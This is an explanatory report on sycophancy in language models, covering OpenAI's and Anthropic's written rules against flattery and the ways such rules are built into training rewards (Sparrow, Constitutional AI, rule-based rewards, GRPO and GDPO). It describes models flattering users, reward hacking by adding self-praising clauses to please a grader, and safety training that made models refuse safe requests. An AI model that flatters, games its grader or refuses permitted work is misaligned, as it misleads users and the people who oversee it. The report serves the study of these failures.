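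OpenAI has since revised the text around this rule several times. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the October 2025 version added that when users show signs of delusion or mania, the model should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. A revision on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is close to what ELEPHANT's framing test measures.

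On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty, and removed most of its detailed guidance on style. Objectivity remained one of the firmer requirements. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not infer one from what they seem to want to hear. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of users who have told ChatGPT that they are committed Democrats. They should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless they explicitly ask for a partisan view. This extends the rule to what a model remembers about a user, which can lead to sycophancy even when the question contains no opinion.

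Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The objection also applies to one of the older sycophancy examples, where the violating reply, "I like whichever president you like!", is obviously wrong even without a specification. The haiku example is more useful because a reader could easily mistake the violating reply for a good one.

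### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It relies more on judgement than on separate rules. Anthropic sums up its aim as a model that is exceptionally helpful while also honest, thoughtful and caring about the world.

Flattery conflicts with both the honesty and the care that Anthropic asks of Claude. *Claude's Constitution* requires Claude to be truthful, calibrated and free of "epistemic cowardice". An earlier Anthropic text used in supervised learning, known as the "soul document", defines epistemic cowardice as giving deliberately vague or uncommitted answers to avoid controversy or placate people. It says Claude should be diplomatic without sacrificing the truth. It also treats sycophancy as a failure of concern for the user's wellbeing, as it does fostering engagement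 or reliance that is not in the person's genuine interest.

The ban on strategic vagueness covers replies that a simple agreement detector would miss. Suppose a user proposes putting their savings into a single stock, and the model replies that everyone's circumstances differ. This reply doesn't endorse the plan, but if the model's assessment is that the plan is reckless, it still tells the user what they want to hear. OpenAI's section on lying covers the same case by forbidding the model to withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding.

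Anthropic asks Claude to be diplomatic, which guards against harshness, and calibrated, which guards against reflexive disagreement, since a calibrated model should not express doubt about a claim it has good reason to believe. Anthropic also wants Claude's helpfulness to come from care for people rather than from a drive to please. A grader that reads only the reply would struggle to check this, because either motive could produce the same praise.

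*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, a draft rule from the research institute Forethought, is more explicit about how to disagree. The model should state its view, give its reason and move on without lecturing, and it should be readier to disagree when the stakes are high. If the user still wants help with a plan the model disagrees with, the model should help unless doing so would cause harm, because the decision is the user's. A grader could check most of this, including whether the model repeats its objection after the user has heard it.

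### How the texts enter training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists conformity with the Model Spec among the things the company considers when choosing reward signals, along with whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. It adds that the relative weighting of the signals shapes the model's behaviour. This describes a composite reward, but OpenAI gives no weights or grader prompts and does not say whether the Model Spec's sycophancy section has its own score.

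OpenAI wrote that account after withdrawing the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy at the time. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes, including a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It does not say that this primary signal scored responses for following the Model Spec, so the episode shows that weighting matters but not how much weight the written rule had.

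In its 2026 account, OpenAI describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec is written mainly for people, and OpenAI uses different techniques to teach models different behaviours. One is deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written policies before it answers. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so a gap between the text and a model's behaviour may mean only that training has not caught up. After the October 2026 revision, CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that current models did not yet fully reflect the new text and that OpenAI was exploring new ways to train models on its principles.

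Anthropic is more direct about using its constitution to compare replies. Its *Claude new constitution*, which announced the January 2026 version, says that Claude uses the constitution to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. Such rankings could train a preference model, making a written principle part of the reward. The announcement does not specify how much the rankings affect training or how often flattery decides them. Anthropic also trains Claude on more specific guidelines, which it says should never conflict with the constitution.

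### Turning a sentence into a criterion

Neither company's rule is ready for a grader to apply as written. Checking OpenAI's rule for objective questions requires comparing replies to different phrasings of the same question, so a grader would need a reply to a neutral version of the prompt as well, as in the method Gaebler and colleagues use. The phrase "solely to agree with the user" is also hard to grade because it concerns the reason for a change of stance, and a model that changes its answer after a user objects may have either given in or noticed a mistake.

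The rule for critiques looks easier, since a grader can see praise in a single reply. A developer could turn the contrast between a "firm sounding board" and a "sponge that doles out praise" into a yes/no test:

> Does the reply name at least one thing that could be improved?

Or the developer could write a conditional rule:

> If the reply praises the work, does it give a reason drawn from the work?

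OpenAI's own examples provide a quick check of both. Read literally, the two criteria give these results:

| Reply in the Model Spec | OpenAI's label | Names an improvement | Gives a reason for any praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku: specific praise, a suggestion and a mention of the syllable pattern | Compliant | Pass | Pass |
| Haiku: specific praise only | Violation | Fail | Pass |
| Definition: accurate and short, with possible additions | Compliant | Pass | Pass |
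| Definition: great, change nothing | Violation | Fail | Fail |
| Definition: agrees that it is lacking, with vague complaints | Violation | Pass | Pass |

The yes/no test catches two of the three violations. It misses the reply that goes along with the user's low opinion of the definition, because that reply does criticise the text. The conditional rule catches only one, because the bad haiku reply gives reasons for its praise and the vague complaints about the definition contain no praise to justify.

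Each criterion can also cause errors that these examples do not show. The yes/no test fails a reply that simply confirms a student's complete and correct proof. A model trained on this test could learn to invent faults, or to call a poem a masterpiece and then suggest a trivial change. The conditional rule would reject a plain "Well done" for a correct sum but accept lavish praise with a trivial or false reason. It would also accept any reply without praise.

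A graded scale can penalise errors in both directions. A grader could, for example, rate how well the praise matches the work's merits, giving 7 when the praise is fully warranted and 1 when there is far too much or far too little. The grader then has to judge the work itself, so if it overrates weak poems, it will reward flattery of them. It may also give middling scores when it is unsure, and a fair reply would then earn about the same reward as a mildly flattering one.

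*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test suite in which GPT-5 Thinking grades OpenAI's models against the Model Spec on a scale from 1 to 7, with 6 and 7 counting as compliant. The suite is an evaluation, and Guo and Wolfe do not present it as a training reward. If a developer rewarded only compliant scores, raising a reply's score from 2 to 5 would earn nothing, while raising it from 5 to 6 would earn the full reward. Training on the raw score would avoid this jump, but it would treat every one-point improvement as equally valuable.

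Guo and Wolfe have the grader score each reply five times and take the median. If each score had a 20% chance of falling on the wrong side of the pass mark, and the errors were independent, the median would be on the wrong side about 6% of the time. But if the grader systematically misapplies the rule, the five scores will probably all be wrong.

Guo and Wolfe give the grader the full Model Spec and a short rubric for each prompt to reduce misunderstandings. They found that the rubrics make grading more accurate, although the Model Spec should be enough in theory. For the haiku, the rubric might be "An ideal response mentions that the poem does not follow the 5-7-5 pattern." This separates the two replies in OpenAI's example without encouraging invented faults, but it is useless for any other poem. A person has to write or check a rubric for every prompt, which is manageable for a test of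 596 prompts but much harder for a training set.

Anthropic's sycophancy classifier uses broader criteria. According to Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), it checks for a willingness to push back, maintain positions when challenged, give praise in proportion to merit, and speak frankly. Under the praise criterion, a model can err by praising too much or too little. "Maintain positions when challenged" does not distinguish between a user who insists and one who supplies evidence, so a grader applying it literally would penalise a model for accepting a valid correction. Anthropic used this classifier to study conversations. Using it as a reward would require another criterion for when the model should change its position.

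### Does the wording of a principle matter?

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model needs a long list of rules by training models on feedback guided by a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". Large models generalised from it well enough to become broadly harmless assistants, but more detailed principles gave better control over particular harms. The general principle probably would not be enough to remove unwarranted praise, because it is a narrow fault that well-meaning people often commit. This is an extrapolation, since the study concerned harmlessness and traits such as a desire for power.

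*C3AI* (Kyrychenko et al., 2025) compared ways of phrasing principles. Positively framed principles that described behaviour matched human preferences better than prohibitions or descriptions of character traits. After fine-tuning, however, models followed the negatively framed principles well and struggled with the positive ones. If this holds for sycophancy, people would prefer a rule such as "Give praise in proportion to merit", but a model would learn "Do not give unearned praise" more reliably. The fine-tuning experiment concerned safety, where a model can follow many principles simply by refusing, which is harder to do when the principle is to give fair feedback.

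*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) makes a much stronger case for prohibitions. When annotators choose the better of two replies, Cheng argues, they compress many considerations that depend on each other and on the context into one choice. A reward model trained on these choices learns surface features that go with approval, such as agreement with the user. Errors, by contrast, are discrete and can be checked one at a time. Each new prohibition rules out some replies and never allows any that an earlier one ruled out. Cheng expects that, with enough prohibitions, almost any remaining reply will be acceptable.

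Cheng presents no new experiments. The supporting evidence comes from methods that learn mainly from bad examples, including one that matched standard reinforcement learning on mathematics problems by penalising wrong answers alone. Mathematics suits this approach because a checker can identify wrong answers. A prohibition on endorsing false claims is similar when the facts are clear, but whether praise is excessive depends on context, as Cheng says positive preferences do.

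Part of the proposed asymmetry also disappears in the arithmetic of training. Consider a penalty of $\lambda$ for endorsing a false claim and a bonus of $\lambda$ for not endorsing it:

$$r - \lambda A \qquad \text{and} \qquad r + \lambda(1 - A)$$

The second reward exceeds the first by $\lambda$ for every reply. Training depends only on the differences between replies' rewards, so both rewards produce the same policy. Prohibitions may still work better if they are easier for graders to apply or for models to learn, but the sign of the reward alone cannot make them work better.

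Cheng also claims that sycophancy is a structural feature of training on positive preferences and that no amount of preference data can remove it. Measurements by Shapira and colleagues suggest the problem is less uniform, since the reward models they tested favoured correction over agreement on most prompts. Cheng cites Sharma and colleagues to argue that Claude is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences, but in their tests Claude 1.3 almost always gave in when challenged. Constitutional AI, which trains models on AI feedback guided by written principles and which Cheng offers as a template, did not prevent that form of sycophancy.

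Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and appropriate tone may be hard to specify through prohibitions, and proposes using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency while leaving the rest to preferences. For sycophancy, this would prohibit undue agreement on facts and leave flattery mostly to the preference reward. This division has some appeal because false agreement is easier to grade, but the preference reward depends on annotators, who may enjoy flattery.

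### Do models and graders read the rules consistently?

A well-worded rule is of little use if the grader and the model apply it differently. *SpecEval* (2025) tests for this by generating prompts from the statements in a developer's specification, then using the developer's own models to judge whether its models' replies comply. Across 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements, it found compliance gaps of up to 20% between developers. Passing would be a minimum standard, since a model and a judge from the same company could share a misreading. A failure is more informative because it shows that a developer's models break the rules even by the standard of its own judges.

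Guo and Wolfe also check the interpretation against human labels. For each prompt, they write hypothetical replies, have people label them as compliant or not, and compare the labels with the grader's verdicts. When the two disagree, a further review determines whether the rubric, the grader or the human label is at fault. The procedure is also sensible for a rule component of the reward, because raising a rule's weight would only increase the damage from a bad rubric.

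On the finished test, GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. These totals cover the whole document and are weak evidence about sycophancy. The 596 prompts test 225 clauses, fewer than three prompts per clause on average, and are simple everyday requests rather than adversarial ones. Guo and Wolfe themselves advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

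Human labels are also less reliable as a standard for flattery than for most rules. In one case from Guo and Wolfe's suite, a bot must reply with a single haiku and nothing else, and people can agree on whether it did. But when Ye and colleagues asked researchers to rate sycophantic behaviours, individual researchers agreed poorly with one another, so a grader that matches one person's labels may have learned that person's taste in praise. With several labels per reply, a developer could see which cases people disagree on, then clarify the rule or give those cases less weight.

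## Training methods: combining rule scores with preference scores

A developer with a grader that scores flattery or undue agreement still has to combine that score with the preference reward. The usual methods come from three safety-training systems from 2022 to 2024, whose developers wanted chatbots that people liked but that also refused dangerous requests. None of the three targeted flattery, but they show how a rule works alongside a preference score.

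### Separate reward models

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. The researchers wrote 23 rules in plain language and asked human raters about each one separately. They then trained one reward model to predict which reply people would prefer and another to estimate whether a reply broke a given rule.

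To choose among several sampled replies, they multiplied the two kinds of score. In outline:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = g\big(r(x,y)\big) \times \prod_i P(y \text{ keeps rule } i)$$

Here $g$ converts the preference reward to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there is one rule. A popular reply with a preference factor of 0.9 but only a 10% chance of following the rule scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while a less popular reply with a factor of 0.6 and a 90% chance scores 0.54. Multiplication therefore makes it hard for popularity to compensate for a clear violation.

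For reinforcement learning they added the scores instead, after normalising each part separately:

$$R(x,y) = \tilde r(x,y) + \tilde s(x,y)$$

The tildes mark the normalised preference and rule scores. Without this step, whichever reward model produced the larger numbers would have had more influence.

Training on preferences alone made Sparrow break its rules more often, so human approval could not replace the rule model. The finished system broke a rule in 8% of conversations in which people tried to make it do so. The rules reproduced in Thompson's *DeepMind Sparrow Dialogue model* cover matters such as financial advice, harmful statements and staying on topic, but none mentions flattery. The closest is a ban on endorsing conspiracy theories, which would rule out one narrow kind of undue agreement.

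### Principles turned into preference labels

Sparrow needed people to label rule violations in more than 14,000 conversations, according to *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harm with a model's judgements based on about ten written principles.

The method has two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt meant to elicit a harmful reply, criticises its answer under a randomly drawn principle, and rewrites it. After several rounds of this, the developer fine-tunes a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model produces two replies to each prompt, and an evaluating model picks the one that better satisfies a principle. The developer then trains a preference model on these choices and on human judgements about helpfulness.

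Let $q$ be the label for a pair, with 1 meaning that reply $y_A$ is better and 0 that $y_B$ is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, fitting the reward means minimising

$$-\,q\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B)\big)-(1-q)\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_B)-r(x,y_A)\big)$$

summed over all pairs, whether a person or a model supplied the label. The result is one reward with no separate rule score and no weight to adjust. A principle's strength depends instead on how many comparisons it decides.

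Suppose people prefer a flattering reply to a plain one 60% of the time, and a model applying a principle against flattery always chooses the plain one. If the model labels a tenth of these comparisons, the flattering reply is chosen 54% of the time and earns the higher reward. The plain reply earns the higher reward only when the model labels more than a sixth of the comparisons. If the model labels half, the flattering reply is chosen 30% of the time and its reward is about 0.85 lower than the plain one's.

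Bai and colleagues did not apply their principles to flattery. In the published instructions, they asked the model to look for content that is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", and they still used human labels to judge helpfulness. Any preference for flattery among the annotators would therefore have carried over into the reward, with no principle to counter it. The method did work on the harmful behaviour it targeted, as crowdworkers preferred the resulting 52-billion-parameter assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm.

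### Graded propositions with fitted weights

A preference model trained to apply a rule can lose some of the rule's detail. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI therefore added rule scores directly to the reward during reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI has used the method in its safety training since GPT-4's launch.

The method first splits a policy into propositions, yes/no statements about a reply such as "Response contains a short apology." A grader reads the prompt and reply and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Rules then rank the possible combinations of propositions. For a request the model should refuse, a refusal with a brief apology ranks above one that scolds the user, and both rank above compliance.

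The total reward is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Each $\phi_i$ is either a proposition's probability or the probability that the reply belongs to a broader class such as "ideal". There were between 18 and 23 of these features, depending on the kind of request. To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four replies of differing quality for each prompt and minimised the average of

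$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(x,y_{\text{worse}}) - R(x,y_{\text{better}})\big)$$

over pairs of replies. The loss for a pair is zero only when the better reply leads by at least 1. Fitting takes the preference reward into account, so a rule receives more weight where people tend to like the replies it forbids. It takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per kind of request were enough for a low error rate.

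The method needed only 518 human-labeled replies, used to tune the grader's instructions. But its accuracy depended heavily on which model did the grading. The smallest model judged propositions correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%.

Mu and colleagues describe propositions about refusals, apologies and tone, but none about flattery. One penalises language that criticises the user's request or values, which guards against harshness. The researchers expect the method to work best for behaviour that is easy to break into explicit statements, and less well for subjective qualities such as good essay writing. Whether praise is deserved is probably closer to these subjective qualities.

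### A rule pushed too far

A safety rule can make a model refuse harmless requests, just as a rule against undue agreement can make it disagree by reflex. Mu and colleagues measured both harmful replies and needless refusals. When people judged the replies, a model trained with human safety labels added to its preference data gave no unsafe replies but refused 15% of safe requests. A model trained with rule scores instead gave 3% unsafe replies and refused 3% of safe requests. A model trained only for helpfulness gave 6% unsafe replies and refused 2% of safe requests.

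They also compared ways of setting the weights on medium-sized models, using automated grading:

| Training reward | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 84.9% | 95.6% |
| Preferences including human safety labels | 99.3% | 75.3% |
| Helpfulness preferences and rules, fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Helpfulness preferences and rules, hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% |
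| Helpfulness preferences and rules, hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% |

(The original column headings appear to be swapped for these rows, so the table follows the accompanying text.)

The hand-set weights ran from 1 for an ideal reply to −1 for one with disallowed content. With those weights multiplied by ten, the model refused about 12% of safe requests, compared with 6% under fitted weights. The difference in refusal rate between the original and multiplied hand-set weights is small enough to be chance. However, only 3% of refusals had the desired style under the original hand-set weights, compared with 68% after multiplication. If a developer lowers the weight on a rule against flattery to avoid harshness, the model might similarly stop following the subtler parts of the rule first.

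The worst case of over-refusal came from preference labels. In the first run on human safety data, the model refused every safe request in the test set, which also gave it a perfect safety score. Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparison data. Only a third of the safe prompts had an example marked bad, so three times as many refusals were marked good as bad. This caused the over-refusal even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. They fixed it by adding refusals marked bad for all the safe prompts.

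Preference comparisons meant to reduce sycophancy could have the same gap. If a dataset contains many replies that rightly correct a mistaken user but few that wrongly correct a user who is right, a reward model may learn to favor corrections whether or not they are warranted.

Rules can also reduce this error if they penalise mistakes in both directions. Mu and colleagues wrote rules that penalised refusing safe prompts as well as complying with unsafe ones. When they added the rule scores to the overcautious reward model trained on human safety labels, the share of safe requests answered rose from 75% to 92%. Rules against sycophancy would similarly need to penalise disputing true claims as well as endorsing false ones, and training would need prompts of both kinds. Mu and colleagues also found that changing the ratio of unsafe to safe prompts in training shifted the balance between safety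 and over-refusal, so the prompt mix affects a rule's strength even when its weight stays fixed.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a user shares a mediocre poem. A flattering answer has a preference score of 2.0 and a plain one has 1.4. If the grader subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the flattering answer only, the plain answer comes out ahead when

$$1.4 > 2.0 - \lambda, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \lambda > 0.6$$

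A developer who chooses $\lambda = 0.8$ has a small margin. Suppose the developer then adds a signal, with weight 0.5, that predicts whether the user will click thumbs-up. The flattering answer scores 1.0 on this signal and the plain answer scores 0.2.

| | Flattering answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| User approval × 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total before the penalty | 2.5 | 1.5 |
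| Total with λ = 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The penalty now has to exceed 1.0 to reverse the order, so the old penalty is too small, although neither the rule nor its weight has changed. OpenAI describes a change of this kind in its account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, in which new signals weakened the one that had held sycophancy in check.

Reversing the order also does not eliminate the flattering answer. Suppose the starting policy gives each answer half the time and $\beta = 2$. Ideal training with the old reward and $\lambda = 0.8$ would leave 40% flattering answers, and adding the approval signal would raise this to 60%. Reducing that share to 5% would take a penalty of about 2.5. The hinge loss that Mu and colleagues used would set the penalty at 2.0 here, because it requires the better answer to score 1 point higher.

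The threshold differs between prompts. Fitting the weights on many prompts gives a compromise, but a developer would have to refit them whenever a component of the reward changes.

### Hard constraints and holistic grading

A hard constraint avoids the need for a penalty that outweighs every other score. The developer sets a pass mark, and a reply that misses it earns nothing from the other components. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, call this a conditioned reward. For a preference reward $r$, a rule score $s$ and a pass mark $t$, it is

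$$r_{\text{cond}}(x,y) = r(x,y)\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[s(x,y) \ge t\big]$$

where the last factor is 1 for a reply that reaches the pass mark and 0 for one that misses it. With a rule against flattery, the flattering answer to the poem would get 0 and the plain one 1.4. Making the approval signal conditional as well would prevent it from rescuing flattery. Rubicon, a rubric-based training system, gives some of its criteria a similar veto.

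This formula can fail because a preference reward has no natural zero. Subtracting 3 from every preference score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, but the poem answers would now score −1.0 and −1.6. The veto would then raise the flattering answer's score to 0, above the plain one's. Giving vetoed answers a fixed penalty below every possible passing score prevents this. *DECOMPOSER* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a penalty in training a model to convert music files into code. Programs that run score between 0 and 1 on each of two rewards, and a program that fails to run gets a negative score on both.

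A hard constraint also magnifies the grader's errors. If the grader wrongly fails a plain reply, no amount of helpfulness can make up for it. If every sampled reply fails, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing about which were better.

Liu and colleagues use conditioning mainly to handle objectives of unequal difficulty. They found that when one objective is much easier, a model often maximises it regardless of how the objectives are weighted. They therefore give the easier reward only to replies that do well on the harder objective, and report that this improved the harder objective more than increasing its weight did. For flattery, the easy objective is probably leaving out praise, and the hard one is judging the work correctly. A developer could give the score for restraint only when the reply's assessment is sound, so that a curt, useless answer would not receive it.

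The remaining option is to let the grader weigh the criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared this with a weighted sum on medical and scientific questions. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labelled them by importance. In the explicit version, a grader checked each criterion separately, and the reward was

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

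where $c_j$ is 1 if the reply meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while pitfalls to avoid had 0.9. In the implicit version, the grader saw the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

The implicit version did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues say fixed weights offer more control and are easier to interpret, but can be brittle. One cause of brittleness is that the formula divides by the total of the weights, so it penalises flattery less on prompts with more criteria. If a rubric includes "The reply avoids unearned praise" as a pitfall and its weights total 5, flattery lowers the score by 0.18. If a longer rubric's weights total 14, the same flattery lowers the score by only 0.06.

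Holistic grading removes that arithmetic, but if the trained model still flatters, the developer cannot tell whether the grader missed the flattery or gave more weight to other merits. The quality of the rubric matters with either grading method. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt. On 1,000 health conversations, models trained with holistic grading scored 35.9% when the rubric writer had a reference answer and 32.0% when it did not. A rubric writer would have no reference answer for feedback on a poem.

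The four ways of combining scores respond differently to a change such as the added approval signal:

| Way of combining | What sets the rule's strength | Effect of adding user approval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The size of the penalty relative to other scores | Flattery can win unless the developer raises the penalty |
| Hard constraint | The pass mark | None, if approval counts only for replies that pass |
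| Preference labels | The share of comparisons the rule decides | Approval-based comparisons reduce that share |
| Holistic grading | How the grader reads the rubric | Unpredictable if the grader sees the approval score, otherwise as in a weighted sum |

### How group normalisation changes the weights

Even a carefully chosen weight may not survive the training algorithm. Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts, DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of $G$ replies. The algorithm compares each reply's total reward $R_j$ with the rest of the group:

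$$a_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The result is the reply's advantage. Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. GRPO doesn't need a second network to estimate how good an average reply would be, because the group supplies that baseline.

Dividing by the standard deviation discards the scale of the reward. In a group of two, the better reply always gets an advantage of 0.71 and the worse one −0.71, whatever the gap between them. If the group contains the two poem answers without the approval signal, a flattery penalty of 0.59 pushes the model towards flattery as strongly as a penalty of 0.61 pushes it away, and a penalty of 6 has no more effect than one of 0.61. Larger groups reduce this problem but do not remove it. The minimal penalty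 that Shapira and colleagues derived assumes a reward with a fixed scale, so it does not apply directly to this algorithm.

*Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning routes for vehicles, describes the division as a hidden weight of $1/\sigma$ on each group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The weight amplifies groups whose rewards differ little and scales down groups whose rewards differ a lot. This can distort priorities that a developer has expressed through the size of the rewards. For instance, a severe penalty for egregious flattery increases the standard deviation of its group, so the division partly cancels the penalty.

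Normalising the total also lets one component dominate. If two components have equal weights and vary independently within a group, but one has ten times the standard deviation of the other, it accounts for 99% of the variance in the total, and the advantage follows it almost exactly. *MO-GRPO* (2025) warns that rewards with low variance can therefore have almost no effect in GRPO. Flattery scores could easily have low variance if a cautious grader gives most replies middling marks.

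The following group of four replies to one user shows the effect. Both components have a nominal weight of 1, and a higher rule score means less unwarranted praise:

| Reply | Preference score | Rule score | Total | Advantage from the total | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusive | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| Frank and clear | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.51 | 1.55 |
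| Frank but terse | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | −0.35 | 0.00 |
| Rambling | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.22 | −1.55 |

GRPO encourages the effusive reply most, even though that reply has the worst rule score. The preference scores have ten times the spread of the rule scores, so the developer would have to multiply the rule's weight by ten to give the two scores equal influence in this group. In another group, the factor might be two or fifty.

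### Normalising each component

The last column of the table comes from normalising each component across the group before adding them. This is the central step in Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), the method that Liu and colleagues propose:

$$a_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

The weights now apply to components with the same spread, so equal weights mean roughly equal influence. In the example, the effusive reply's high preference score and low rule score cancel out, and the frank, clear reply is reinforced most. GDPO then normalises the summed advantages across the whole training batch, which keeps their overall size stable as the developer adds components. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

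Liu and colleagues developed GDPO because GRPO gives different combinations of rewards the same advantages. For example, if two replies are scored on two yes/no criteria and one reply meets neither, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it meets one criterion or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for meeting one and 1.41 for meeting both.

A simpler change is to keep GRPO but omit the division by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that this removes the bias towards groups with little variation, but also reduces what the model learns from questions where only a few replies are correct. Reward components with a larger spread also still contribute more to the total. When Liu and colleagues tried this change on tool use, the model learned to make correct calls but not to format them properly.

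GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both correctness and format in that task, over five runs. On competition mathematics with a length limit, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3 percentage points for one model and 2.3 for another, while keeping more answers short. The method's inventors reported these results, which concern rewards that a program can check. Other groups have since adopted the method for rewards that need a language model as judge. Kim and colleagues use it to combine musical accuracy with a rubric of 12 yes/no checks for readable code, and *APE* (2026) uses it for image generation, where a vision model scores several test points.

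With a flattery grader, separate normalisation could magnify noise. Suppose four replies all contain fair praise, and the grader scores them 0.90, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.92. Dividing their differences from the mean by the standard deviation gives −1.22, 0, 0 and 1.22, slightly larger than the normalised rule scores for the effusive and frank replies in the earlier table. The model would then learn from meaningless differences. A yes/no criterion avoids this when every reply passes, because identical scores give zero advantage. However, if the grader mistakenly fails one reply out of 16, that reply's normalised rule score is −3.75, and training strongly discourages it even though it met the criterion.

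## Training reports: rubrics that name flattery, and how models exploit them

In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published reward rubrics for its Kimi K2 model that penalise flattery by name. Researchers at Ant Group and Zhejiang University did the same in August for a system called Rubicon. Both groups penalise replies that open by complimenting the user's question and replies that praise themselves. Neither group's description of its rules gives a figure for how much they reduce sycophancy, so most of the evidence is indirect and comes from studies of how models exploit rubrics and graders.

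### Kimi K2's self-critique

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes the training of a model with about a trillion parameters. When a program can check a reply, as with mathematics and code, the reward depends on the check. For open-ended requests such as creative writing, K2 writes several replies to a prompt, then acts as grader, comparing them in pairs and ranking them.

The grader uses core rubrics for general values, prescriptive rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking (raising the score without improving the reply), and rubrics that Moonshot's data team writes for particular instructions. Moonshot taught K2 to judge replies before reinforcement learning began, by including preference datasets in its supervised fine-tuning.

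Both the core and the prescriptive rubrics address flattery. The core criterion "Objective and Grounded Interaction" favours replies that avoid "unwarranted flattery or excessive praise directed at the user or their input". The word "unwarranted" leaves room for deserved praise, and another core criterion favours an empathetic tone where the conversation calls for one. The prescriptive rule, "Responses must not begin with compliments directed at the user or the question", makes no exception for good questions.

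Moonshot's other published prescriptive rule penalises any clause explaining why the reply is good or how it met the request. Such a clause does little for a human reader but might raise a grader's score. Moonshot lists both these clauses and opening compliments as reward hacking, which suggests that its grader had been favouring compliments too, even though they were addressed to the user.

None of these criteria has a published weight. Moonshot can mark rubrics as mandatory, but K2 "retains the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors". The grader may still rank a flattering reply first if it is also the most informative, and the rubric doesn't show how much flattery lowers a reply's ranking. Those priors come partly from preference data. If the people who labelled that data preferred flattery, the grader may have learned to rank it higher, and the rule then has to overcome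 a bias in the model that applies it.

During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating the grader on K2's replies to tasks with checkable answers. This corrects a grader that prefers a wrong proof to a right one, and Moonshot expects the improvement to carry over to subjective tasks. This training could help with undue agreement on facts, since endorsing a false claim is an error much like a wrong proof. It probably helps less with flattery, because the answer to a mathematics problem contains no information about how much praise a poem deserves.

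Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favour replies that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. This is because the core criterion on clarity rewards a single definite answer when the user expects a choice, and the prescriptive rules penalise disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". Neither of the two printed prescriptive rules mentions hedging, so either the printed list is incomplete or the grader applies the rule on self-justification broadly.

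A penalty on hedging could cause sycophancy. Suppose a user thinks an undated letter comes from 1790, and the evidence fits 1790 and 1800 equally well. The honest reply is that either date is possible. If the grader marks that reply down, the policy can avoid the penalty only by confirming the user's date, which is undue agreement, or rejecting it, which is reflexive disagreement.

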